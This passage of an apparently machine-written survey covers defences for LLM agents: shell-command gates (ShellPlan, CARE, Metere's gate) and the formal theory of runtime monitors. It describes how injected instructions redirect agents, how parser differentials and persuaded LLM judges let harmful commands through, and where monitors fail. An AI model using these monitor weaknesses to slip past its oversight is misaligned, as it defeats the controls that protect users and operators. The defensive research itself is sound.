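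The state premise, that nothing changes between the check and the action, needed separate protection, so ShellPlan checks an output path again as it opens the file. Li tested this 1,000 times while another program kept replacing a folder with a link to a place outside the workspace. ShellPlan never wrote outside the workspace, but it crashed with an unhandled error 741 times. These failures were safe, but an agent that needed the file could not have continued reliably.

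### Results on attacks and ordinary work

ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack cases in Li's six test suites. That total overstates how many distinct attacks were tested, because some cases may appear in more than one suite and many are variations on common templates. An attacker would also look for cases outside the suites. The theorems and the tests of their assumptions are stronger evidence because they cover commands that nobody has tried.

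Li also compared four setups in complete agent runs, using ten models, nine attack tasks and ten benign tasks.

| Protection | Successful attacks, out of 90 | Benign tasks completed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 |
| Gate from an existing coding agent | 56 | 84 |
| LLM judge | 6 | 87 |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 |

Of the 19 benign task completions lost with ShellPlan, 15 came from four of the ten tasks, which deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan does not support. The six frontier models completed 56 of 60 benign tasks with ShellPlan, including all 36 that involved standard development work. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33 without protection. Nobody was available to approve escalated commands, so an agent had to find another way or fail, and stronger models were much better at rewriting a refused command.

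The external evaluation used commands that Li had not designed. Before running it, Li fixed the procedure and predictions for 60 recorded agent runs and 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, a public collection of shell commands paired with English descriptions. In the 48 runs where agents worked on bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps, or 75.2%. In the other 12, which used the agent framework OpenHands, it admitted none of 108. Every command in those 12 runs began by changing folder, and ShellPlan does not track the current folder.

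ShellPlan admitted only 434 of the NL2Bash commands, or 28.5%. Some of the others were not read-only, so not every refusal was a mistake. One admitted command gave a different result from Bash, although Li had predicted no mismatches. A nested command received empty input instead of the data Bash would have passed it, so ShellPlan printed an incomplete line. Nothing harmful ran, but an agent could act on the wrong output. Because the model writes commands for Bash, ShellPlan has to match Bash's behaviour as well as its own plan.

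The guarantee also becomes narrower when the policy permits more. When Li allowed a test runner, which executes the project's own code and has no specification, 44 of the 398 admitted steps had effects outside the read-only policy, and the test runner caused all 44. A gate can check only the commands that reach it. When Li installed ShellPlan in an existing coding agent, the agent's start-up routine ran a program specified by an untrusted project before the model had requested anything.

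### Normalising a command before judging it

ShellPlan requires the developer to replace the shell. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, keep the shell and try to improve how the checker interprets commands. CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form, without executing it, by removing wrappers, simplifying quotation marks and undoing some kinds of encoding. Liu and colleagues describe the aim as "bounded normalization, not full semantic recovery".

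CARE then gives the standardised command four scores between zero and one. They measure the risk of the type of operation, the sensitivity of the files involved, the match with known dangerous patterns, and suspicious structure. The total is

score = 0.3 · operation + 0.3 · files + 0.3 · patterns + 0.1 · structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. In between, it denies the command if one of the scores gives strong evidence of danger, and otherwise asks an LLM judge. In one of the paper's examples, a harmful command scores 0.60 for its operation and zero for everything else. The total is 0.18, so the command goes to the judge, which correctly denies it. An operation score of 0.45 would have given a total of 0.135, and CARE would have allowed the command without consulting the judge.

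On a test set of 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, CARE caught 75.91% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.91% of the safe ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raises detection to 96.82% before the judge is involved, but the share of safe commands blocked rises to 23.10%. At the normal setting, agents completed 57.00% of a set of benign tasks, compared with 57.33% without CARE.

Even with these figures, more than half of the commands CARE blocks would be harmless if 1% of all commands were dangerous. Liu and colleagues calculate that out of 10,000 commands, CARE would catch about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block 90 safe ones.

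The LLM judge reduces false alarms but can also undo correct warnings. The researchers had a model write 600 attack commands and ran them in a container. Without protection, 74.83% succeeded. The success rate fell to 37.33% when CARE blocked every borderline command, but only to 52.50% when the judge decided the borderline cases. The same model wrote and judged the attacks, which may have made it more likely to approve them.

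CARE checks a standardised version of the command, but the shell runs the original, so the design still depends on the two versions having the same effect. Ali and Smith list conversion to a standard form among the causes of parser differentials, because programs can convert the same text differently. CARE was weakest against commands disguised with escape characters and encodings, where a correct conversion matters most. If its parser fails, CARE denies the command if it finds high-risk words and otherwise continues with the evidence it has.

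### Refusing whatever the parser does not model

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a stricter gate for supercomputers, where an agent can start a job on thousands of processors with one command. The gate is part of Enclawed, a security system made by Metere's employer. It extracts the job's programs, size, duration and account from the command and any script the command refers to, then compares them with the site's policy. It refuses any job it cannot parse, including one with an unknown option, an unclosed quotation mark or a variable whose value it cannot determine.

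Metere chose not to use an LLM judge, partly so that an auditor can reproduce every decision from the policy and the command text. With fixed rules, there is also no judge for an attacker to persuade, whereas the false claim of approval persuaded Ray's judges to make an exception.

The gate doesn't edit the command, so the shell still receives the original text. Refusing unfamiliar syntax prevents detected parsing failures, but not errors where the parser accepts syntax and misreads it. Metere reports two defects of this kind. In one, the command changed folder before submitting a script, so the gate examined one file while the scheduler would have run another. In the other, the gate counted a request for two machines with 32 processes each as two processes instead of 64, so a correctly set limit of ten would not have blocked it. Metere fixed both, the first by refusing relative script paths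 after a change of folder.

In a test with 16 agents, the gate denied all 24 jobs that came from planted instructions and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. The legitimate jobs came from scripted tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how often the gate would refuse unusual but valid work at a real site. Even if they had been a random sample of such work, accepting all 108 would be consistent with a true refusal rate of almost 3%.

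| | ShellPlan | CARE | Metere's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to syntax that the parser cannot read | Escalates | Denies if it finds high-risk words; otherwise keeps scoring | Refuses |
| What runs after approval | The checked plan | The original command | The original command |
| Main remaining weakness | A program that departs from its specification | A dangerous command with a low score | Accepted syntax that the parser misreads |

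### The price of refusing unfamiliar commands

A gate that refuses some commands can still be no more burdensome than the ones developers already use. Li found that ShellPlan escalated 7.45% of 161 legitimate read-only commands, while two existing agents escalated 17.39% and 22.98%. The agents that escalated fewer than 4% wrongly allowed 12 to 53 of 316 commands that were not read-only, except for one whose policy did not match, which allowed more. ShellPlan allowed none of the 316.

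How much the gate disrupts work depends heavily on how the agent habitually writes commands. All 345 commands in the 12 OpenHands runs began with a change of folder, so a developer would have received about 29 approval requests per run. Someone who has to approve that many harmless commands is likely to stop reading them closely, and then the gate's refusals offer little protection. If nobody is available to approve them, the agent can do almost nothing through the shell until it writes commands differently.

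In the recorded runs, ShellPlan escalated 221 read-only steps, 198 of them because they changed folder or used a line-numbering program that it doesn't support. Li proposes supporting both. Adding the program requires a specification and a test of its options. Tracking the current folder is riskier, because every later path then depends on the gate's record of that folder matching the operating system's. The first of Metere's two defects arose from such a mismatch. Each extension allows some more legitimate work but also adds another way for the checker and the executor to interpret a command differently.

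Administrators can measure the burden before accepting it, because Metere's gate has a mode that records its decisions without blocking anything. They can count how many commands in their own workload the gate would refuse and decide which constructs are worth supporting. The gate offers no protection in this mode, so the trial needs either an agent with limited permissions or a person who reviews the agent's commands.

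A refusal, like a parse failure, does little harm if the agent can rewrite the command, but it can do more if it interrupts a task halfway. The office assistant can avoid most refusals because it does not need a shell. Its developer can define a small grammar for listing files, deleting them, sending email and making payments, reject repeated names, and pass the parsed values straight to the program that acts on them. Few legitimate requests would fall outside this grammar. The developer of a coding agent has a harder choice, since the agent is useful largely because it can run commands that nobody specified in advance.

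## Runtime monitors and the theory of edit automata

Some of the firm's rules, such as the daily payment limit, depend on what the assistant has already done. Another such rule might forbid email once the assistant has opened the payroll file. A component that enforces these rules needs a memory. Computer scientists have studied runtime monitors of this kind since the 1970s, and their theory specifies exactly which rules a monitor can enforce, provided that it observes every action correctly.

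### The reference monitor

In a study for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a user or program to access a file or other resource and blocks the attempts that the rules forbid. It has to meet three requirements:

- The system always invokes it, so no access avoids the check.
- No user or program can tamper with it.
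- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

In the office assistant, the monitor would sit between the parser and the executor. If the assistant could also pay suppliers through a shell that bypasses the monitor, it could evade a limit on the payment tool. If it could edit the file where the monitor stores the day's total, it could reset the total to zero. The third requirement makes it possible to confirm that the other two hold. A few lines of code that add up payments meet this requirement better than an LLM judge, whose behaviour nobody can test completely.

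A monitor can meet all three requirements and still be unable to enforce a particular rule, because it has to act before the rest of the run has happened.

### What a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most of the protection mechanisms in operating systems belong to this class. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, the rules whose every violation shows up in some finite beginning of the trace. Let P be the set of traces, finite or infinite, that comply with the rule. The argument has three steps:

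1. The monitor observes one run. It can therefore enforce only a rule that each run meets or breaks by itself, which Schneider calls a property.
2. The monitor does not know what the program will do next. Suppose a finite trace x breaks the rule, but some longer trace that begins with x complies. The program might stop after x, so the monitor has to prevent x, and this also prevents the longer trace. To enforce exactly P, the monitor needs a rule under which no continuation of a violating trace complies.
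3. The monitor has to halt the program after finitely many actions. Every infinite trace that breaks the rule must therefore have a finite beginning that already breaks it.

A rule that meets the conditions in all three steps is a safety property.

The first step excludes rules about information flow. Whether the assistant's emails reveal anything about the payroll depends on what it would have written if the salaries had been different, so checking the rule means comparing several runs. Dongol's definition of a leak, described earlier, also needs two runs. A firm can still use a stricter rule that is a safety property. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file, and its monitor needs only two states. The monitor starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and halts the program if the program then tries to send anything.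 This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

The second step excludes rules that the program can satisfy later. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* list "Every request is serviced" among the rules that halting monitors cannot enforce. A deadline can turn such a rule into a safety property. Schneider's example is a limit on how many seconds anyone can be denied a resource. For the office assistant, the firm might require that no payment remain unconfirmed for ten further actions. A monitor can enforce this by halting the assistant after the ninth. The trace then complies with the rule as written, but the firm never gets the confirmation it wanted.

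Some safety properties cannot be enforced by any halting monitor. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) repeats Schneider's point that a monitor may lack enough control over the system, such as over the passage of time. In the earlier example of the public contracts folder, time keeps passing after the monitor halts the assistant, and the folder stays open.

Halting monitors have the practical advantage of being easy to combine. Schneider showed that several running together enforce all their rules, so the firm can write one monitor for payments and another for email. Monitors that can add actions are harder to combine, because an action that one adds may break a rule that another has already checked.

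### Four machines that edit a trace

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats a monitor as a machine that transforms traces. Its input is the sequence of actions the program attempts, and its output is the sequence that takes effect. The paper defines four such machines, which differ in what they can do with an attempted action.

| Machine | Let the action through | Halt the program | Drop the action and continue | Output other actions first |
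|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Suppression automaton | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insertion automaton | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edit automaton | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The truncation automaton is Schneider's halting monitor. Most of the gates described earlier resemble suppression automata, because they block a call and let the agent try something else.

In a paper from 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, simplified the edit automaton to three components, (Q, q₀, δ). Q is a set of states, which may be infinite, and q₀ is the state in which the machine starts. The transition function has the form

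δ : Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·})

where A is the set of actions and the dot stands for no output. Given the current state and the next attempted action a, δ returns a new state and either an action to output or the dot. If it returns an action, the machine outputs that action and a remains the next input. If it returns the dot, the machine removes a from the input without any output.

These two moves can express everything in the last row of the table. To let the action a through, the machine outputs a copy of it and then removes the original. To halt the program, it removes every later action. It can also move to a state that records the actions it has removed, and output them later. Q may need infinitely many states because there is no limit to how many actions the machine might have to record.

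### Soundness, transparency and effective enforcement

A monitor that never outputs anything satisfies any rule that permits inaction, but it is useless. The theory therefore has two requirements. Let M(x) be everything that machine M outputs when the program attempts the trace x. If x is infinite, M(x) may be infinite too.

Soundness: M(x) ∈ P for every trace x

Transparency: if x ∈ P, then M(x) ≅ x

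The symbol ≅ means that two traces are equivalent. A machine effectively enforces P if it is sound and transparent for every trace the program might attempt.

The developer decides which traces count as equivalent, and the choice depends on the system. Closing a file twice usually has the same result as closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files may not matter. Two equivalent traces must either both comply with the rule or both violate it. Even so, if a developer carelessly declared all compliant traces equivalent, a machine that never output anything would count as transparent. The strictest choice is equality, which requires the machine to output every compliant trace unchanged. Ligatti and colleagues used equality for their main results in 2005. A machine that can enforce a rule under equality can also enforce it under a looser relation.

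Two examples from Ligatti and colleagues show what the abilities to suppress and insert actions add. In the first, users must authenticate when they log in, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated one alone. A suppression automaton can drop the unauthenticated login, because the result is equivalent if an authenticated login follows and permitted if none does. In the second, passengers on a San Francisco cable car may show their ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. When a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, an insertion automaton first inserts the action of showing it to the driver. Suppression therefore works for an action that is suspicious and unnecessary, and insertion works for a required action that can safely happen twice.

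The weaker variant of the definition, conservative enforcement, requires only soundness. The stronger variant, precise enforcement, also requires the machine to let each action of a compliant trace through before it considers the next one. Ligatti and colleagues recommend precise enforcement where a delay would change what the program does. This applies to interactive programs that need the result of one action before they continue, as most agents do.

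If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, all four machines precisely enforce exactly the safety properties, so the extra powers make no difference. Suppose that a finite trace x breaks the rule but has a compliant continuation. To be sound, the machine must change something in x if the program stops there, but it must let every action of x through unchanged if the program goes on to comply. It cannot do both, so a rule with such a trace is not precisely enforceable.

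The machines differ again if something else restricts what the program can attempt. Ligatti and colleagues describe a program that acquires a resource, uses it up to twice, and always releases it. If an administrator reduces the limit to one use, a suppression automaton can drop the second use and let the release through. A truncation automaton would have to halt the program at the second use, leaving the resource unreleased. An agent that follows a plan verified in advance is similarly restricted. But the office assistant chooses each call as it goes, and an attacker may redirect it, so its developer has to assume that it might attempt any sequence of calls.

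### A payment held until its confirmation

Suppose the firm adopts the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The assistant can list files, make a payment, or record an employee's confirmation that all payments so far are correct. The employee checks the payments against the invoices, so the confirmation does not depend on the money having left the account.

A finite trace complies with this rule if it contains no payment after its last confirmation. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding actions back. If the trace attempted so far complies, the automaton outputs everything it has held, followed by the current action. Otherwise, it holds the current action too. Its state is the sequence of actions it is holding.

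| Step | State before | Input | Output | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing held | List | List | Nothing held |
| 2 | Nothing held | Pay | None | Pay |
| 3 | Pay | List | None | Pay, list |
| 4 | Pay, list | Confirm | Pay, list, confirm | Nothing held |
| 5 | Nothing held | Pay | None | Pay |

Step 4 takes four transitions of δ. The machine outputs the payment, the listing and the confirmation one at a time, using temporary states to record what it still has to output, and then removes the original confirmation from the input. The assistant has now attempted list, pay, list and confirm, and the machine has output the same four actions in the same order, as transparency requires. If the run ends after step 5, the attempted trace breaks the rule, but the output complies because it still contains only those four actions, and the second payment never reaches the bank.

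A halting monitor has to decide at step 2, when the assistant attempts the first payment, but the first two actions don't show whether a confirmation will follow. If the monitor allows the payment and the run ends there, the payment is left unconfirmed, so the monitor is not sound. If it halts the assistant, it also cuts short compliant runs in which a confirmation would have come next, so it is not transparent.

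The other two machines each lack a necessary ability. A suppression automaton can hold the payment back but cannot output it later, and an insertion automaton cannot hold it back. The insertion automaton could output the payment with a confirmation of its own and then halt, but this would forge the record that the rule requires and cut short any compliant run that continued differently.

At step 3, the machine also holds a harmless listing, because outputting it before the payment would change the order. A developer who doesn't care about the order of payments and listings could choose a looser equivalence and let the listing through immediately.

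### Renewal properties

The same method of holding and releasing actions works for many other rules. In 2003, Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can effectively enforce every property of finite traces, provided that the empty trace complies and an algorithm can decide whether any given trace complies. The result is so broad partly because effective enforcement sets no limit on delay, so a machine that holds back a thousand actions and releases them together at the end is still transparent.

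Some programs, such as web servers, may run indefinitely. A machine might then hold an action forever, even though the trace complies. In 2005, Ligatti and colleagues identified a class of rules for which this cannot happen, which they called infinite renewal properties. P is a renewal property if, for every infinite trace x,

x ∈ P if and only if infinitely many finite beginnings of x belong to P

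The payment rule meets this condition. A compliant run with infinitely many payments also has infinitely many confirmations, and the prefix ending at each confirmation complies. If the payments stop, every prefix that includes the confirmation covering the last payment complies. In a run that breaks the rule, some payment is never confirmed, so only the finitely many prefixes that end before that payment can comply.

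Edit automata can effectively enforce every renewal property, again provided that the empty trace complies and an algorithm can check finite traces. The proof uses the machine from the table, which outputs what it holds whenever the attempted trace complies, and considers three cases:

- If the attempted trace is finite, the machine outputs its longest compliant beginning. This is the whole trace if the trace complies.
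- If the trace is infinite and complies, it has infinitely many compliant beginnings. Every action that the machine holds is therefore released at the next one, and in the end the output equals the input.
- If the trace is infinite and breaks the rule, it has only finitely many compliant beginnings. The machine outputs the longest of them and then nothing more.

The empty trace has to comply because the machine may have output nothing when the run ends.

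When equivalence means equality, edit automata can enforce almost no properties other than renewal properties. The program might stop at any moment, so the output must comply each time the machine finishes processing an action. The output of an infinite compliant run therefore has infinitely many compliant prefixes. The exception is a run that, after some point, has only one compliant continuation, which the machine can compute. The machine can then stop reading the input and output the rest itself. Ligatti and colleagues consider this case of little practical importance.

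The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties (rules that a program can still satisfy after any finite trace), and some rules that are neither. The table shows the payment rule alongside examples from the 2005 paper.

| Rule | Safety | Liveness | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never access a private file | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation | No | Yes | Yes |
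| Every round of obtaining credentials ends in a login, and nobody logs in as the administrator | No | No | Yes |
| Every opened resource is eventually closed, with two or more resources | No | Yes | No |
| The run ends | No | Yes | No |

The last rule fails the condition because every finite trace complies with it. An endless run breaks the rule but has infinitely many compliant beginnings, so a monitor never reaches a point where it should intervene. Harnesses use a step limit instead, which is a stricter rule and a safety property.

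The rule about resources shows how a small change to the payment rule would put it out of reach. Suppose that every payment needs its own confirmation, and the assistant attempts

pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, …

Every payment eventually receives its confirmation, so the infinite trace complies. But at least one payment is always waiting for confirmation, so no finite prefix complies except the empty one. The machine would hold every action forever, and the firm would pay nobody even though the assistant had done nothing wrong. No edit automaton can therefore enforce this version of the rule under equality.

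A looser equivalence solves the problem. If the firm does not care about the order of separate payments, the machine can output each payment as soon as its confirmation arrives, giving pay 1, confirm 1, pay 2, confirm 2, and so on. Whether a monitor can enforce a rule therefore depends on both the rule and which outcomes the firm treats as the same.

### The objection of Bielova and Massacci

In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) tried to prove that an edit automaton drawn by Ligatti and colleagues for a small market enforces the market's rule. They expected this to be an exercise in applying a theorem from Ligatti and colleagues' own paper, but they could not do it. The theorem's proof constructs an automaton for any given rule, and the one it constructs for the market behaves differently from the one in the drawing.

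In the market, customers take apples and pay for them, in either order. The drawn automaton outputs both actions once the customer has done both. If a customer takes apples and then does something other than pay for them, the automaton drops the taking and outputs a warning. Bielova and Massacci built part of the automaton from the proof and compared it with the drawn one. The numbers in the table are quantities of apples.

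| Input | Output of the drawn automaton | Output of the constructed automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1, take 1 | Take 1, pay 1 | Pay 1, take 1 |
| Take 1, pay 2, take 2 | Warn | None |
| Take 1, browse, pay 2, take 2 | Warn, take 2, pay 2 | None |
| Pay 1, browse, pay 2, take 2, browse | Browse, warn | None |

The first trace complies, and the two automata's outputs for it differ only in order, which the market's rule treats as equivalent. The other three traces break the rule, so the constructed automaton outputs their longest compliant beginning, which is empty in each case. In the third row, the customer tries to take one apple without paying and then buys two honestly. The drawn automaton lets the honest purchase through, while the constructed one blocks the whole trace.

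Bielova and Massacci found that the constructed automata form a narrow class. At each step they output either everything they hold or nothing, so their output is always a prefix of the input. Developers can write many edit automata outside this class, including ones that issue warnings or drop one bad transaction and continue. The theorem guarantees that some automaton enforces the rule, but a developer who has written a different one still has to prove that it enforces it too.

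The drawn automaton also did not behave quite as they expected from its English description. They expected the browsing in the third trace to appear in the output as well. For the fourth trace, they could not tell from the description whether a customer may start a second purchase before finishing the first. The original paper gives the market's rule only in words, so they had to formalize it themselves.

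The more serious problem is that the definitions let the machine output any compliant trace that is still possible if the program breaks the rule. Soundness requires only that the output comply, and transparency applies only to compliant traces. Suppose the office assistant attempts three payments of €200 under a daily limit of €500. A machine could let the first two through and replace the third with a payment of €100 to a stranger. The day's total is €500, so the output complies. Transparency does not apply, because the attempted trace broke the limit. By the definition, this machine effectively enforces the rule just as well as one that drops the third payment.

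This gap matters a great deal for a monitor meant to handle attacks, since a successful attack typically produces a trace that breaks the rules. It also matters for ordinary mistakes. If the assistant omits the confirmation for one payment under the rule with separate confirmations, the constructed automaton holds every later action until that confirmation arrives, even payments the employee has confirmed. An automaton that held only the unconfirmed payment would be much more useful.

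In 2002, Bauer and colleagues called one automaton a more effective enforcer than another if it left more traces unchanged. If two automata accepted the same traces, the better one had the smaller average edit distance between input and output, meaning the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The definitions of 2003 and 2005 omit this comparison.

Later theorists responded to the objection by adding conditions on how a monitor repairs a bad trace. One condition, called predictability, resembles continuity in calculus. If the input is close to a compliant trace, the output must be close to that trace too. What this rules out depends on how the developer measures distance. Edit distance would not distinguish the two machines in the payment example, since dropping the third payment and redirecting it each count as one edit. Another approach, corrective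 enforcement, has the developer define an ordering of traces and requires the output to rank at least as high as the input. An ordering that lets a monitor remove payments but never add or change them would rule out the payment to the stranger. Both approaches require the developer to specify what a good repair is as well as what a violation is.

### What the theory assumes about its input

The theorems describe sequences of symbols. For them to apply to a real system, the symbols have to correspond to what the program does and the monitor has to control them. In 2003 and 2005, Ligatti and colleagues discussed several ways in which this can fail, some of which apply to every monitor and others only to edit automata. The main assumptions are these:

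- **The set of actions is known.** The set A may be infinite, so a payment can have any amount, but everything relevant that the program can do must correspond to some member of A. An algorithm also has to be able to decide which finite traces comply.
- **The monitor observes each action correctly.** If a program can reach a device directly, the monitor misses what it does there. A parser differential also breaks this assumption.
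- **The monitor can withhold each action.** While an edit automaton holds an action, the program has to continue as if the action had succeeded. This is impossible if the program needs a reply from an outside system, and holding an action can also change its effect if the effect depends on when it happens.
- **The monitor can produce each action that it inserts.** Bauer and colleagues give the example of two parties exchanging signed documents. If one signs and the other refuses, the monitor cannot complete the exchange, because it does not have the second party's key.
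- **The program cannot alter the monitor.** This is one of Anderson's original requirements.

Later refinements of Schneider's model relax the third assumption by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. A halting monitor must be able to prevent an action, but an edit automaton also needs the program to continue without the action's result.

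LLM agents can violate the first three assumptions, since their actions start as text that programs may misread, and many of their tool calls return results that the agents need immediately. The payment example avoids the problem of immediate results only because the employee can confirm a payment from the invoice. If the rule required the bank's confirmation instead, the automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but the bank would never send one without receiving the payment.

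## What monitors can enforce when tool calls cannot be undone

An edit automaton gets its extra power from delaying actions. For example, it can hold a payment until a later action shows whether the run complies. Delaying is much harder with a tool-using agent, because the model usually needs the result of one call to choose the next. Many tool calls also cannot be undone, so a monitor that allows one too early cannot correct the mistake.

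### Actions that must return a result

If a monitor holds back the office assistant's request to list "drafts", the model cannot choose a file to delete. The theory of edit automata does not cover this problem because it assumes that a monitor always receives the program's next action, even after suppressing every earlier one.

Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, proposed a more realistic model called the mandatory results automaton. It monitors programs that wait for the result of each action before they continue. They note that the edit-automaton model cannot represent even a two-line program that reads an input and prints it, because the second line needs the result of the first.

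The automaton sits between the program and the system that carries out its actions. It has four components, (E, Q, q₀, ∂). E is a set of events, which includes both actions and results, Q is a set of states, and q₀ is the initial state. The transition function is

∂ : Q × E → Q × E

Whenever the monitor receives an event, it moves to a new state and outputs one event, either an action for the system or a result for the program. The monitor can therefore change results, which an edit automaton cannot do. In one of Ligatti and Reddy's examples, a program requests a list of files. The monitor forwards the request, receives a list that includes a hidden file, and returns the list without that file. Similarly, the office assistant's monitor could remove the payroll file from a listing before the model receives it.

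In another example, a program requests a shutdown of the computer. The monitor shows a confirmation prompt and passes on the shutdown only if the user clicks "OK". The same design works for payments, since the assistant's call can wait while the employee answers. But the monitor must decide on the call before seeing the assistant's next action, because the assistant does not continue until the monitor responds.

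Ligatti and Reddy therefore rank these automata above Schneider's halting monitors and below edit automata, which can look arbitrarily far ahead before deciding. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) showed that monitors in this model can enforce every safety policy and some liveness policies.

A monitor for an LLM agent can sometimes delay calls a little longer than this model assumes. If the LLM emits several calls in one response, the monitor can inspect all of them before it runs any. It can also answer a payment call with "payment queued" and send the money later. The agent can then continue, unless its next step needs the bank's reference number.

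### Actions that a monitor can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) divides actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent by stopping the system, and those it can only observe. Its main example of the second kind is the tick of a clock. In the office, the monitor can prevent the assistant's emails and payments, but it can only observe an incoming invoice or the employee's decision to withdraw permission.

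Basin and colleagues compare two rules. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by blocking logins, even though it cannot prevent the failure or stop the clock. The second requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If three time units pass after a request without a delivery, the run still complies, but the next clock tick breaks the rule. A monitor of this kind can stop the system but not the clock, so it cannot enforce the deadline.

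Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, so being a safety property is not enough. Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold:

- Every violating trace has a finite beginning that ends in a controllable action and has no compliant continuation.
- An algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one.
- The empty trace complies.

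A rule that the public contracts folder must close within ten minutes fails the first condition, because the violation happens when time runs out. If the rule instead forbids any link that does not expire automatically, the assistant violates it by creating such a link, and the monitor can block that action.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) replaces the two classes with a lattice that orders actions by how much control the monitor has over them. This finer scale matters because a monitor can have one kind of control without another. For example, the office monitor can block a payment, but it cannot insert the employee's confirmation without forging it.

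### A gate that has to decide at once

Ray applies this theory to LLM agents. Ray's gate allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action based on that action, the effects so far and, where a rule requires one, a judge's score. The gate cannot revise its decision later.

Soundness means the same as before, but transparency is stricter here than in effective enforcement by edit automata. If the proposed sequence complies, the gate's output must match it after every step, so even a temporary delay violates transparency.

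Theorem 1 covers rules that software can check exactly. Apart from rules that forbid every trace, a gate can enforce a rule if and only if

- the rule is a safety property, and
- a machine with the gate's kind of memory can recognise every finite trace that has not yet broken the rule.

This memory consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers for data, and counters, which may be separate for each payee.

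Ray proves that these conditions are sufficient by running the recognising machine alongside the agent and blocking any action that would put the machine into a bad state. With a daily limit of €500, this gate allows two payments of €200 and blocks a third. Its output never breaks the rule, and it never interferes with a compliant run.

In the other direction, suppose a gate could enforce a rule that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace x breaks the rule even though every finite beginning of x has a compliant continuation. If the agent proposes the actions of x one by one, each action still leaves a compliant continuation, so transparency requires the gate to allow it. The gate therefore allows all of x and fails to enforce the rule. Ray shows that the same limit applies to gates that make random choices.

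Ligatti and colleagues had already found that only safety properties can be enforced precisely, which also means without delaying actions. Ray extends the result to actions with unlimited data and identifies the memory a gate needs. But the theorem assumes that the gate can block every action in the trace, and a gate can't block clock ticks. If the trace includes them, the developer also has to check Basin and colleagues' first condition, because the theorem alone could count a deadline as enforceable when the gate would have to stop the clock to enforce it.

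### The payment rule again

An edit automaton can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate must decide at once, so it has the same problem as the halting monitor in the earlier example. It is not sound if it allows the payment, because the confirmation may never come, and it is not transparent if it blocks the payment, because it may alter a compliant run.

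Substituting another action for the payment does not help either. A note to the employee alters a compliant run, and an equivalent payment still sends the money. Edit automata can enforce this rule and every rule that gates can, so gates are strictly less powerful (Ray's Proposition 1).

The gate fails because, as defined, it cannot hold an action and release it later. Ray attributes the gap to irreversibility, but a payment is irreversible only after the bank has received it. A developer can restore some of the ability to hold actions with a payment queue or with staged execution, which prepares effects and commits them later.

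The firm can also reverse the order and require a confirmation before each payment. This requirement is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it exactly. The drawback is that runs that pay first and confirm later no longer comply.

### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

A rule that never blocks anything may contain a mistake. For example, the firm might forbid email after an event called "revoke", while the harness records the event as "revoked". A developer would want software that checks whether any sequence of actions could break a given set of rules.

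Ray proves that no algorithm can always determine in advance whether a rule can ever fire if rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Given a program, Ray constructs a rule that simulates one instruction with each action and is violated when the program halts. Determining whether this rule can fire would therefore determine whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do in general. A gate can still enforce the rule, because each new action requires only one update.

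The check becomes possible for a restricted class of rules. Their counters can only increase, and each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. Counters for different payees cannot affect one another. These restrictions allow two simplifications:

- With a limit of €500 and payments in whole euros, every total above 500 has the same consequence. The checker needs only 502 values, which are the totals from 0 to 500 and "over the limit".
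- If the assistant can exceed the limit for some payee, it can do so in a run that involves only that payee. The checker can therefore examine one payee instead of all of them.

The remaining search is finite and in PSPACE, meaning it can be done with memory polynomial in the size of the input, although it may still take a long time.

The restricted class covers spending caps, rate limits, authentication before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. The gate can enforce a daily cap by keeping a separate counter for each payee and date, so no counter has to reset at midnight. It needs a trusted clock to supply the date.

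Some ordinary business rules fall outside the class. If a refund restores part of the day's allowance, the counter has to go down. A rule against paying a supplier more than it has invoiced compares two counters, which can have the same effect. A developer may still be able to analyse one of these rules by hand, but Ray's theorem doesn't guarantee that software can.

Basin and colleagues found a similar limit on deciding whether a monitor can enforce a given rule. A program can decide this if a finite-state machine can describe the rule, but not in general if the description also needs a stack.

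### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

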